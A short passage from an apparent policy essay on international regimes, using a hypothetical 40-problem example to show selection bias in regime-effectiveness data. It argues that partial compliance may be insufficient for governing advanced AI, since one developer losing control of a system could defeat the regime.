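Leaving out problems for which states never created a regime can make malignity look less important than it is. In a hypothetical set of 20 benign and 20 malign problems, states create regimes for 18 of the benign problems and solve 12, but create regimes for only 6 of the malign problems and solve 3. The success rates for benign and malign problems are then 67 and 50 per cent among those with regimes, but 60 and 15 per cent among all problems. There is still no regime limiting AI capability, so the second comparison is the relevant one, but neither dataset can provide it.

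Finally, the odds are for a significant improvement in behaviour, which may not be enough for AI. Persuading most factories to stop making a chemical prevents most of the damage, but a regime that persuades most AI developers to control their most capable systems could still fail if one of the others loses control.
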